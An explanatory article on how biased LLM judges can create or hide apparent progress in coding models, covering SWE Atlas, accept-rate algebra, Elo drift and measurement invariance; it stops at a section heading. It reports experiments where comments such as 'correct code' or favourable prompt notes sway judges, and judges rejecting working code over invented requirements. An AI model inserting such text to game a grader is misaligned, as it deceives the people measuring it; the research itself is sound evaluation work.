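# Measuring the progress of coding models with biased LLM judges

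## What does an LLM judge measure when it scores code?

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write computer programs, and their developers release new versions every few months. To compare a new release with an old one at coding, researchers give both the same programming tasks and grade the results. The grader is often another LLM, called an LLM judge. It receives a task and the code that a model wrote for it, and returns a verdict, a score or a preference. When researchers average the scores for each release and plot them over time, they look like a measurement of progress.

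Whether an LLM judge's scores measure progress in coding models depends on what the judge responds to. If it rewards a coding style that newer models have adopted, scores can rise from one model generation to the next even though the code works no better. The older grading method, running the code, does not have this particular weakness.

### Grading by running the code

Suppose the task is to write a Python function `median(values)` that returns the median of a list of numbers, returns `None` for an empty list, and leaves the caller's list unchanged. An executed test is a short program that calls the function on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. Three tests might check that `median([3, 1, 2])` gives 2, that `median([4, 1, 3, 2])` gives 2.5, and that `median([])` gives `None`. A solution passes if all the tests succeed.

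A benchmark is a fixed collection of such tasks, and a model's pass rate is the share it solves. Because models give different answers on different attempts, researchers usually report pass@k. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the percentage of problems for which a model produces a passing solution within k attempts. A pass@1 of 50% means the model solved half the problems with one attempt at each.

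Comments and variable names don't affect the results of these tests, and neither do requirements that the tests' author forgot to check. For example, a function that sorts the caller's list in place returns correct medians and passes all three tests, though it breaks the last requirement of the task. A fourth test that compares the list before and after the call would catch this error.

### The same behaviour in two styles

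Here is one working solution:

```python
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    n = len(s)
    if n == 0:
        return None
    m = n // 2
    return s[m] if n % 2 else (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

And here is another:

```python
def median(values):
    """Return the median of a list of numbers, or None if it is empty."""
    # An empty list has no median.
    if not values:
        return None

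    sorted_values = sorted(values)
    middle = len(sorted_values) // 2

    # With an odd count, the middle value is the median.
    if len(sorted_values) % 2 == 1:
        return sorted_values[middle]

    # With an even count, average the two middle values.
    return (sorted_values[middle - 1] + sorted_values[middle]) / 2
```

The two functions return the same answer for every list of numbers, so no test of their behaviour can tell them apart. They are equally good evidence of capability, meaning how often a model produces code that does what the task requires. They differ in coding style, meaning the features of code that can vary without affecting its behaviour, such as naming, comments, length and structure.

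Code quality covers what a program's maintainers value beyond correct behaviour, such as readability and fit with the rest of the project, and it includes some features of style. Descriptive names probably help the next programmer, but a comment that repeats the line below it probably doesn't, and some projects would ask the contributor to delete it. So a judge that prefers the second function is not necessarily making a mistake, but it is a mistake to read that preference as a difference in capability.

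### Three ways to ask a judge

In pointwise judging, the judge scores a single solution on its own, either as correct or incorrect or on a scale such as 1 to 10. Crupi and colleagues tested the yes-or-no form. They gave eight models a task description and one candidate function, with no reference solution or tests, asked whether the function was correct, and then ran the real tests. The best judge, GPT-4-turbo, accepted half of the wrong implementations, which is its false-accept rate. A judge's true-accept rate is the share of working solutions it accepts. GPT-4-turbo is several generations old, so we shouldn't assume current judges have the same false-accept rate, but any judge that doesn't run the code still has to infer its behaviour from the text. On a 1-to-10 scale, a judge could also give the terse median function a 7 and the commented one a 9 without having found a fault in either.

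In pairwise judging, the judge compares two solutions to the same task and picks the better one, or sometimes declares a tie. This suits cases where a scale would be vague, because the judge can choose between two answers without an agreed meaning for a score of "7". But correctness doesn't separate the two median functions, so a judge that has to pick a winner will choose based on the comments, the names, the length or some other difference that doesn't affect whether the code works.

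A rubric is a list of weighted requirements, and the judge decides separately whether the solution meets each one. The table applies an invented rubric to both functions and to a third version that looks like the commented one but sorts the caller's list in place.

| Requirement | Weight | Terse | Commented | Commented, sorts in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct median for odd and even counts | 3 | yes | yes | yes |
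| `None` for an empty list | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| Caller's list unchanged | 3 | yes | yes | no |
| Variable names describe their contents | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Has a documentation line | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Score out of 10 | | 8 | 10 | 7 |

With accurate grading, the broken version comes last by only one point. If the judge overlooks the in-place sort, the broken version scores 10 and beats a terse function that works. The weights matter as much as the judge here, because whoever wrote the rubric made style worth two of the ten points.

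### Why use a judge at all

Tests need a machine that can still run the code. An old task's project may depend on a package version that is no longer available, or on a web service that has shut down, and somebody has to rebuild or preserve that environment before the tests can run. According to the Test Writing page of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, a benchmark of software engineering tasks, Scale AI has engineers build a Docker image for each project (in effect a saved copy of a working machine) with every dependency already installed. Without such an image, a judge can still grade the stored code, because it needs only the text.

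Existing tests can also be too weak to trust. Crupi and colleagues checked the 230 Java problems in the CoderEval benchmark and found nine where an empty function passed the tests, and 17 more where a function containing only a return statement did. Better tests would fix this, but experts would have to spend time on every problem.

Behaviour is the wrong thing to test for some work. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, so a behavioural test should give the same result before and after. If the task is to move duplicated code into a shared package, a model that creates the package but leaves the duplicate in place has done half the job, and the program still runs perfectly. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the refactoring tasks in its benchmark, using the same minimal harness, the software that gives a model its tools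 and steps. Each model would have passed 60–80% of the tasks on tests alone. When the rubric also counted, the best model completed 38.6%.

### From single scores to a trend

The simplest way to track progress is to have every release attempt the same tasks, have the judge score each solution, and plot the mean score for each release. If the verdicts are yes or no, the mean is an acceptance rate, which looks like a pass rate even if no one ran the code.

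Pairwise verdicts need a common opponent, and one option is to have the judge compare each new release's solutions with stored solutions from a single older model. If the judge prefers the new release on 55 of 100 tasks, prefers the baseline on 35 and declares 10 ties, and a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 60%. A rate of 50% would mean parity with the baseline. The measure becomes less able to distinguish models as they improve, because two releases that both beat an old baseline nearly every time end up a point or two apart.

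A fitted rating avoids that by using matches between many models. The usual formula, familiar from chess, gives each model a rating R and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

A program then searches for the ratings that make the observed wins and losses most likely. A lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of 64%. Only the differences between ratings matter. Two releases that were never compared directly can still be compared through the opponents they share.

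All of these calculations take the verdicts as given, so a win the judge awarded for tidy comments counts as much as a win over a solution with a bug.

### How SWE Atlas uses its judge

SWE Atlas has 284 tasks in three groups, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, carries a different share of the weight in each.

The 124 tasks in Codebase Q&A ask questions about how a large program behaves, and the model answers in prose, so there is nothing to execute. According to the Codebase QnA page of Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a task counts as solved only if the answer meets all of them. Tasks have an average of 10.5 criteria, according to the paper. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of met criteria, independently of one another, about one in ten perfect answers would fail. At 3%, more than one in four would fail.

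Test Writing (90 tasks) combines LLM judging with running the tests. The model writes tests for an existing program and lists them in a manifest, which the judge checks for accuracy. The new tests must then pass when run on the working program and fail after the evaluators remove the code under test. Finally, the judge applies a rubric, but only the items on whether the tests cover the required cases affect the score. Items on naming patterns or the reuse of helper functions are used only for analysis, so the headline score excludes much of the judge's assessment of style.

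For the 70 Refactoring tasks, the project's tests must pass before the judge reads the changes against a rubric. The rubric's mandatory items include maintainability and the removal of leftover code, so the score for these tasks deliberately includes code quality. The judge is instructed to say whether the described feature is present and not to form its own opinion of the code.

Raghavendra and colleagues compared the judge with human graders on 200 rubric decisions and report a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-5 reached 0.84 and Gemini 3 Pro 0.78. When Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times each, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the items. The human comparison is more informative, since a judge with a consistent bias would also give the same verdicts each time.

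The paper also tracks progress across Anthropic's Claude Opus models, from version 4.1 (August 2025) to version 4.7 (April 2026), on 30 tasks from each group. Every release improves on the one before in all three groups. The judge comes from the middle of the same family. Because the same judge scored every release, a change of judge cannot explain the rise, and the paper advises others to fix the judge version too. But the trend is reliable only if the judge is equally strict with Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.7, and the human comparison did not test this because it covered answers from only Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. The executed checks give some reassurance for Test Writing and Refactoring, but none for Codebase Q&A.

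The harness can also affect a model's score. Opus 4.7 scored 41.9% overall in Anthropic's Claude Code and 38.9% in the minimal harness. In July 2026, Scale Labs raised the minimal harness's step limit for newer models from 250 to 500, so part of a later gain on its leaderboard could come from the extra steps.

### Model ratings of AI research

A second series applies model grading to work records. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes an index of how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) its model Claude performs. The R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the levels: at AL0 AI is not involved, at AL3 it does large chunks of the work under close human direction, at AL4 it completes most of a task from a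 general instruction while a human supervises, and at AL5 it works with no human in the loop. Anthropic put 26% of its R&D work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* calls the index a prototype and reports that Anthropic built it from internal records, including Slack messages. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. This method is closer to pointwise judging than to anything in SWE Atlas, and no test can be run to check whether Claude "led" a project. A rater that works from written records might also respond to how people, or Claude, write up the work. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

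METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at the company. This differs from the share of work that Claude leads. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was free to publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

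## When does judge bias create or hide progress?

Suppose a judge scores code from 1 to 10 and adds half a point to any solution with a documentation line. If every release of a model writes such lines equally often, all the average scores are too high by the same amount, and the differences between releases are still right. If newer releases write them more often, part of any rise in the average score comes from documentation lines.

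### Splitting the trend in two

Write the average judge score of model generation g as

S_g = C_g + B_g,

where C_g is the capability effect, the part of the score that comes from how well the code works, and B_g is the style offset, the part that comes from its style. The trend between an old release and a new one is then

S_new − S_old = (C_new − C_old) + (B_new − B_old).

A judge bias that is equal for both releases cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. If the bias grows between releases, the scores rise by more than capability does, and if it shrinks, they understate the real progress.

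The offset depends on both the judge and the models. In the example, it equals 0.5 times the share of solutions that have a documentation line. If that share rises from 20% to 80%, the offset rises from 0.1 to 0.4, and the average score goes up by 0.3 points even though the judge is the same and the code works no better. Using a fixed judge version, as the *SWE Atlas* trend does, therefore doesn't rule out a false rise. If the share instead fell from 80% to 20% in newer releases, the average would drop by 0.3 points, which could hide a real improvement of the same size.

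When scores are capped at 10, a solution that already deserves a 10 gains nothing from the bonus. The average offset therefore shrinks as models improve, even if the judge treats every release alike.

Nearly equal offsets do occur. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an example from outside coding, four models recommended titles and an LLM judge checked whether those titles were in a catalogue. The judge came from the same company as one of the four models, Claude. Compared with human labels, the judge's errors lowered the measured rate by 4.1 percentage points for Claude's titles and by 3.9 points for the other three models' titles, so they would distort a comparison between Claude and the rest by only 0.2 points. The evidence is fairly thin, though, because the judge made only 24 errors, too few to rule out a modest difference, and the people who labelled the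 titles could see its verdicts, which may have pulled their labels towards the judge's.

### When the judge accepts or rejects code

With yes-or-no verdicts, we can calculate how the judge's errors affect the trend. Let p be a model's true pass rate, s the judge's true-accept rate and f its false-accept rate. The apparent pass rate, meaning the share of solutions that the judge accepts, is

a = s·p + f·(1 − p).

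If 40 of 100 solutions work, a judge with s = 0.9 accepts 36 of them, and with f = 0.2 it also accepts 12 of the 60 that fail. It accepts 48 solutions, so a model that solves 40% of the tasks appears to solve 48%. Epidemiologists use the same formula for medical screening tests, which also miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to LLM judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) do the same in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, and warn that some reported improvements may come from the judge's errors.

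The table compares an older release with a newer one in four invented cases, with s = 0.9 throughout.

| What changes | True pass rate p | False-accept rate f | Apparent pass rate a | True gain | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judge's leniency | 0.40 → 0.40 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.48 → 0.57 | 0 points | 9 points |
| Only the model's capability | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.62 | 20 points | 14 points |
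| Only leniency, with a strong model | 0.90 → 0.90 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.83 → 0.845 | 0 points | 1.5 points |
| Both leniency and capability | 0.40 → 0.60 | 0.20 → 0.35 | 0.48 → 0.68 | 20 points | 20 points |

**False progress.** In the first row, both releases solve 40 tasks out of 100. The judge accepts 12 of the older release's 60 failures and 21 of the newer release's, so the newer release appears to score nine points higher. The newer release's style could cause this, for example if careful-looking comments distract the judge from a bug. Newer models might also make subtler mistakes, such as a median function that fails only on an unusual input, which is harder to catch than one that returns the mean. The apparent progress is false in either case. Only measurement can show how much f differs between models.

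**Progress that the judge hides.** In the second row the judge is equally strict with both releases, and six points of real progress still go missing. Rearranging the formula shows why:

a = f + (s − f)·p.

Each point of real progress adds only s − f points to the apparent pass rate, here 0.7. When a model starts to solve a task that it used to fail, the judge's chance of accepting its solution rises from f (20%) to s (90%). Statisticians call s − f Youden's J. In the experiment by Crupi and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo accepted half of the wrong implementations, so its J could be at most 0.5, and a real gain of 20 points would have raised the apparent pass rate by at most 10 points. Lee and colleagues give the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything, so every model scores 100%.

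The same rearrangement shows that, with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the judge overstates the pass rate of any model whose true rate is below about 67% and understates it for any model above that. A release with a true pass rate of 40% is measured at 48%, and one at 90% is measured at 83%. A plot that runs from weak releases to strong ones is therefore too flat, even though the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

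**Two errors that cancel.** In the last row the apparent gain equals the true gain, but only by luck. If s stays fixed, the change in the apparent pass rate is

a_new − a_old = (s − f_old)·(p_new − p_old) + (1 − p_new)·(f_new − f_old).

The first term, the change in the capability effect, is 14 points. The second, the change due to leniency, is 6 points, and counts as part of the style offset if style caused the leniency. Someone who ran the tests on both releases would find that the judge's gain exactly matched the true gain, and might trust the judge with the next release. If that release solved 80% of the tasks and f stayed at 0.35, the judge would show a gain of 11 points when the true gain was 20.

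### Does the bias fade as models improve?

In the third row, f rises by as much as in the first, but the false gain is only 1.5 points, because the judge can wrongly accept only code that fails and this model fails less often. A 15-point rise in the false-accept rate adds 9 points (15% of 60) when a model solves 40% of its tasks, but only 1.5 points (15% of 10) when it solves 90%.

This helps only a little on benchmarks that models have nearly solved. The real differences between releases there may also be only a point or two, so a false gain of 1.5 points can still put the wrong model first.

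The argument also covers only failing code. A judge might reject working code because it is terse, and newer models might avoid that by writing more comments. Suppose the true-accept rate rises from 0.90 to 0.95 for this reason. That adds 2 points to the apparent pass rate of a model that solves 40% of its tasks and 4.5 points to that of a model that solves 90%. This kind of bias matters more as models improve, so it helps to measure s and f separately instead of relying on one figure for the judge's accuracy.

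### A comparison with the wrong sign

Error rates that differ between models can reverse a ranking as well as exaggerate a gap. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, whose correct answers are known. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but two judges rated it less accurate, by 12.7 points (Mistral Large) and 11.5 points (Gemma 4 31B).

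Both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's, which means it could barely tell Gemma 3's right answers from its wrong ones. Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 on Qwen's answers and 0.18 on Gemma 3's. Family preference can't explain Gemma 4 31B's result, because it underrated Gemma 3, the model from its own family.

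The same problem was milder on the mathematics questions. Gemma 3 led by only 0.3 points, and the differences in J could have been due to chance, but the judges put it behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points. The experiment involved neither code nor successive releases of one model, and Fiedler did not test whether style was the cause. The biology judges were also poor. Still, the experiment is a real case of two judges agreeing on which model was better and both being wrong.

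### What a style advantage adds to a rating

Pairwise judging needs a different calculation. Rearranging the chess rating formula, called Elo, turns a win rate w into a lead of

400 × log10(w / (1 − w)).

Suppose two releases are equally capable, so that an unbiased judge would pick each half the time. A judge biased toward the newer one's style picks it in 55% of comparisons. That gives the newer release a lead of 400 × log10(0.55 / 0.45), or about 35 Elo points.

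A judge doesn't have to be very bad to do this. Fiedler points out that the accept-rate formula also works for win rates, if p is the share of comparisons in which people prefer the newer release. Suppose people prefer each release in half of the comparisons. If the judge picks the newer release in 90% of the comparisons where people preferred it and in 20% of those where they preferred the older one, the newer release's win rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 55%.

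Suppose each further release beats its predecessor by the same margin, again on style alone. Rating leads add up, so the third release is 70 points above the first, the fourth 105 and the fifth 139. The formula predicts that the fifth release would win 69% of its comparisons with the first, although it solves no more tasks.

The accumulation probably has a limit, because a model that already comments every function can't gain much from more comments. Once all new releases share the same style, they all get the same offset and the false rise stops. But the older releases keep their old style, so the 139-point gap between the first and fifth releases remains on the leaderboard.

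A judge's preference for a newer style can create more apparent progress as models improve, even if the judge never misses a bug. A judge might always pick the working solution when only one of the two works, but pick the newer style 60% of the time when both work or both fail. If each release solves 40% of the tasks, independently of the other, both succeed on 16% and both fail on 36%, so style affects 52% of the comparisons. The newer release wins 55.2% of all comparisons, a lead of about 36 Elo points. If each release solves 90%, the two get the same result on 82% of the tasks, and the newer one wins 58.2% of the comparisons, a lead of about 57 points. Real models tend to fail on the same hard tasks, so style would affect even more comparisons.

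### Measurement invariance

Psychologists met this problem long before LLM judges existed, because they compare test scores between groups of people. In their terms, a fair comparison requires measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability have equal expected scores, whichever group they belong to. For coding models, the groups are model generations, and two releases that are equally good at the tasks should get the same average score from the judge.

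A common way to state the condition uses a straight line for each question or subtest:

expected score = intercept + loading × ability.

The intercept is the score at the zero point of the ability scale, and the loading is how fast the score rises with ability. Invariance requires both to be the same in every group. The accept-rate formula, a = f + (s − f)·p, has the same form, with f as the intercept and s − f as the loading. A judge is therefore invariant if s and f are the same for every release, even if it is inaccurate. For example, the judge that showed 14 points of a 20-point gain was invariant, and it never showed a gain where there was none.

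*Position* (2025), which criticises the use of human tests on AI systems, applies invariance to personality questionnaires given to both people and language models, and treats it as necessary for comparing the two. It also describes a weaker form, metric invariance, in which the loadings are equal but the intercepts may differ. Metric invariance would not be enough for a trend in judge scores, because a higher intercept for newer models would raise their scores even if the models were no better.

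### The precedent of rising IQ scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose over much of the twentieth century, a pattern called the Flynn effect. Psychologists disagreed about whether later generations were more intelligent or something else had raised their scores. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004), in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*, treated this as a question of whether the tests were invariant across cohorts (people tested in different years). If a test is invariant, researchers can attribute the gains to the abilities it is supposed to measure.

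They examined five datasets. Three were Dutch: adult scores on the Wechsler intelligence scale from 1967 and 1999, scores on the Differential Aptitude Test from 1984 and 1995, and scores on a children's test from 1982 and 1993. For the other two, they reanalyzed data that other researchers had published.

The method, multigroup confirmatory factor analysis, uses the fact that an intelligence test has several subtests, such as vocabulary and arithmetic. If the later cohort differs only in ability, it should gain more on subtests with higher loadings, meaning those that depend more on that ability. Suppose two subtests have equal loadings, but the later cohort gains six points on one and one point on the other. Higher ability alone doesn't explain that pattern. To check for such patterns, analysts first fit a model in which the intercepts and loadings are the same for both cohorts and only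 the distribution of ability can differ. They then refit it, letting the intercepts and loadings differ too. If the first version fits clearly worse, the test is not invariant.

Wicherts and colleagues rejected invariance across cohorts. In some but not all subtests, they found uniform bias, a constant gap between the expected scores of equally able people from different cohorts. The half-point bonus for a documentation line is a similar bias when only newer releases write one. The rise in f in the table adds 9 points for a model that solves 40% of the tasks and 1.5 points for one that solves 90%, so its effect is not uniform.

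Their result means that we cannot treat the whole rise in scores as a rise in ability, although people's abilities may still have changed. A trend in coding scores from a judge that is not invariant has the same problem.

The items of a rubric could serve as subtests. If newer releases gained a lot on descriptive names and nothing on correct behaviour, a general rise in capability would be a poor explanation. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies a related family of psychometric models to LLM judges, with variations of the judge's prompt as the test items. But it leaves biases such as a preference for longer answers to future work, so it does not settle whether judges are invariant between models.

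Factor analysis also can't detect a judge that slightly raises newer models' scores on every item in proportion to the item's loading, because this bias produces the same pattern as higher ability. Psychologists have to rely on such patterns because they can't observe intelligence directly, but researchers who study coding models can run some of the code and check whether the judge favors newer models' solutions over older models' solutions with the same test result.

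## Which features of code sway LLM judges?

The most direct way to find out what a judge responds to is to change the appearance of code with a known test result, but not its behaviour, and ask the judge again. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, using solutions that people had submitted to AtCoder, a programming contest site. For each of five languages (C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), they picked 200 beginner problems, took one correct and one incorrect solution to each, and removed the comments. The incorrect solutions ran but gave wrong answers, so a judge couldn't catch them by spotting a syntax error.

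Six LLM judges read each problem with one solution, reasoned step by step and answered "correct" or "incorrect". They then judged the same solutions again after one of six changes:

- **Claimed correctness:** the comment "correct code" at the top.
- **Expert author:** a comment saying that an expert wrote the code and that it works.
- **Novice author:** a comment saying that a beginner wrote the code and that it may contain mistakes.
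- **Misleading description:** two or three comments that misstate what the code does.
- **Random names:** a string of 24 random letters in place of each variable name.
- **Unused function:** an extra function at the top that the program never calls.

### More lenient or just less accurate?

Moon and colleagues report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect solutions, because a single figure would hide the direction of the effect. The first accuracy is the true-accept rate, s, and the second is 100% minus the false-accept rate, f. A comment that makes the judge more lenient raises accuracy on correct code and lowers it on incorrect code, and one that makes the judge stricter does the reverse. If both accuracies fall, the judge has become worse at telling correct code from incorrect code.

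When GPT-4o judged Python, the comment "correct code" raised its accuracy on correct solutions from 84.7% to 92.2% and lowered its accuracy on incorrect ones from 63.1% to 51.0%. The comment made the judge more lenient toward both, but its ability to tell them apart, s − f, fell only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.43.

The table shows GPT-4o's accept rates on Python after each change. The last two columns show the accept-rate formula's results for a model that solves 40% of its tasks, if all of its solutions acquired the feature.

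| Change to the code | True-accept rate, GPT-4o | False-accept rate, GPT-4o | Shift in apparent pass rate, GPT-4o | Same shift, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 36.9% | | |
| Claimed correctness | 92.2% | 49.0% | +10.3 points | +16.7 points |
| Expert author | 84.6% | 39.2% | +1.3 | −0.8 |
| Novice author | 79.6% | 29.0% | −6.8 | −8.1 |
| Misleading description | 60.5% | 17.5% | −21.3 | −9.1 |
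| Random names | 87.3% | 44.6% | +5.7 | +10.5 |
| Unused function | 77.7% | 32.8% | −5.3 | −1.1 |

A ten-point gain from a two-word comment would be a large false improvement on most leaderboards. The gain would shrink only slightly as models improved. With GPT-4o as the judge, the same comment would add 8 points to the score of a model that solves 90% of its tasks.

A comment's effect is hard to predict from its meaning. The expert-author comments are longer and also claim that the code is correct, but they barely changed either judge's verdicts. The bare claim of correctness had a much larger effect on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model. It raised the model's acceptance rate from 49.0% to 83.3% for correct Python solutions and from 16.5% to 41.9% for incorrect ones.

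Misleading descriptions made the judges much stricter. GPT-4o's accuracy fell most on correct Java solutions, from 86.5% to 59.8%. In one example from Moon and colleagues, the judge repeats the false description in its reasoning and rejects a working program because of it. That verdict is wrong as a measure of capability, but a judge of code quality should mark the program down, because a false comment is a defect that a maintainer would want to fix.

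Larger judges weren't more resistant to misleading descriptions, which moved accuracy by an average of 20.8 points for GPT-4o and 16.1 for GPT-4o-mini, and by 19.1 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 11.7 for the 8B version. The Llama comparison is less informative than it looks, because the 8B judge accepted only 12% of the correct Python solutions before anyone added a comment and so had little room to become stricter.

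### Long names and dead code

Random names made judges more lenient in 80% of the cases that Moon and colleagues tested, even though people usually find such names harder to read. To test whether length mattered, they gave Gemini 2.0 Flash Python code with random names of 1 to 48 letters. One-letter names made it slightly stricter than the original names did. Longer names made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length.

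The experiment can't show whether judges would also reward the longer, descriptive names in the second `median` function, because it made names longer and removed their meaning at the same time.

Adding one unused function had no consistent effect. On Python, it lowered GPT-4o's accept rates and raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Adding eight made the programs worse and five to six times as long, but Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted more of them, 89% of the correct solutions instead of 80% and 53% of the incorrect ones instead of 37%. Moon and colleagues note that they can't separate the effect of apparent complexity from that of length.

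These changes are also artificial. None adds accurate documentation or helpful comments, which are more likely to differ between model generations. The experiments show that text with no effect on the code's behaviour can move a judge by ten points or more, but they don't measure how far ordinary good style would move it.

### Asking the judge to write tests

A judge that has to work through test cases might be less influenced by comments. Moon and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.0 Flash on Python code. The model wrote at least three inputs with their expected outputs, then used these cases to reason about the code. It never ran the code, so it could make mistakes in the expected outputs and in tracing what the program would do.

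The new procedure helped against misleading descriptions, whose effect on correct solutions shrank from 10.8 points to 3.3. It helped less against the claim of correctness, which still raised acceptance of correct solutions by 8.1 points (8.4 before) and of incorrect ones by 6.7 points (11.7 before). The judge's average accuracy on unaltered code also fell from 71.6% to 66.8%. Running the same tests would have avoided the tracing errors.

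All six judges were models from 2024 or early 2025, already old when Moon and colleagues presented the work in March 2026. We therefore shouldn't apply the figures to a current judge such as Claude Opus 4.5, which grades *SWE Atlas*. A crude comment like "correct code" may no longer sway current judges, but something subtler still might. Anyone who relies on such a judge can easily repeat the experiment, since it needs only solutions with known test results and a script that edits them.

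### Notes about the code

What the evaluator tells a judge can also sway it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) added notes to the judge's prompt without changing the code. They asked three judges to pick the better answer in 5,352 pairs from CodeJudgeBench, each with one right answer and one wrong one. The pairs cover writing code, repairing code and writing unit tests.

Each note described the answer shown first favourably, or at least differently from the other, whether or not the description was true. One note called it a refined revision and the other answer an unrefined draft. Another described its tone as confident and constructive and the other answer's as hesitant. For the two open judges, Zhao and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, so the note sometimes accompanied the right answer and sometimes the wrong one.

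With the note about tone, the small open model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B picked the first answer in 92.6% of code-writing comparisons when that answer was right and 91.6% when it was wrong, so the code had almost no effect on its choice. Without any note, it was already close to guessing, picking the first answer in 61.0% of comparisons when that answer was right and 55.7% when it was wrong. With the note, its verdicts were also more consistent, but no more accurate. When Zhao and colleagues asked the same question twice, the model gave the same answer 86% of the time with the note and 59% without.

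Qwen3-4B was a better judge, and the notes affected it less. When a note claimed that the first answer was a refined revision, Qwen3-4B picked the first answer 56% of the time, up from 46%, averaged over the two orders. Telling a judge which answer came from the newer release might have a similar effect, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test this. Their figures for Qwen3-4B leave out about half of the code-writing comparisons because the model never gave a usable verdict on them.

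The researchers tested the third judge, a GPT model, only with the right answer placed first. The note about refinement raised its accuracy on code writing from 80.0% to 89.2%. This doesn't show that it judged better, because a judge that picked the first answer more often would also score higher. Nearly all of the gain came from pairs that the benchmark rates as medium or hard. Accuracy on hard pairs rose from 60.2% to 75.0%, while accuracy on easy pairs was already 96.9%, leaving little room to rise. The benchmark bases these ratings on how often strong LLM judges get a pair right, so the note had the most effect on pairs that judges struggle to tell apart.

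When measuring a trend, evaluators can avoid bias from notes in the prompt more easily than bias from comments in the code. They write the prompt, so they can leave out model names, release dates and anything else that distinguishes the answers. Comments are part of the model's output, and evaluators can't remove them without changing what they are comparing.

### Judges that reject working code

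The judges in these experiments often accept incorrect code. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five judges correct and deliberately broken versions of more than 700 short programs. They found that rejecting correct code, which they call overcorrection, was more common than accepting broken code.

Three prompts differed in how much the judge had to write. One asked only whether the code met the requirement, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected version if the answer was no. On the HumanEval benchmark, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs under the shortest prompt, 58.5% when it had to explain its answer and 73.2% when it also had to propose a fix. Its false-accept rate fell from 2.4% to zero. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the most recent of the five judges, the share of correct programs rejected rose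 much less, from 26.2% to 36.0%.

Stricter judging can make progress look smaller than it is. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o's s − f on HumanEval is 0.71, so a real gain of 20 points would appear as about 14, while with the longest prompt it is 0.27, and the same gain would appear as about 5. Switching from the shortest prompt to the longest between two releases would distort the comparison far more, because the judge's true-accept rate would drop from 74% to 27% and the newer model would appear much worse than the older one.

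The judges' stated reasons suggest that overcorrection is mostly not a reaction to style. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. Of these, 48% cited a supposed logic error, 14% cited an invented requirement, 13% cited a supposed mistake at a boundary, such as the last item of a list, and 12% misread the task. Complaints about readability were rare.

But a judge's explanation may not reveal what caused its verdict. When GPT-4o's explanation contradicted its verdict, GPT-4o had usually rejected code that the explanation described as acceptable. Moon and colleagues report a similar example, in which a judge reasoned soundly about broken code with the "correct code" comment but then accepted it. Jin and Chen didn't give the judge terse and commented versions of the same code, so their results can't show whether terse code is falsely rejected more often. They also concede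 that some task descriptions are ambiguous, so a few of the rejections may have been fair.

Their remedy was to check rejections by running the code, which works only where tests can run. When a judge rejected a program and offered a fix, they ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on additional tests that GPT-4o wrote, and overturned the rejection if the original passed. On HumanEval, this cut the average false rejection rate across the five judges from 54.8% to 16.3%, but slightly raised false acceptances for most of them.

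With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o accepted between 2% and 11% of the broken programs in this study, depending on the benchmark, but it accepted 37% of the incorrect Python solutions in Moon and colleagues' experiment. Those solutions were contest submissions containing real mistakes by people trying to solve the problem, which may have been harder to spot than deliberately inserted bugs. The two experiments also used different prompts. A judge's error rates therefore apply only to a particular combination of judge, prompt and code, and a figure from one benchmark can't simply be used to correct scores on another.

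### Formatting, length and order

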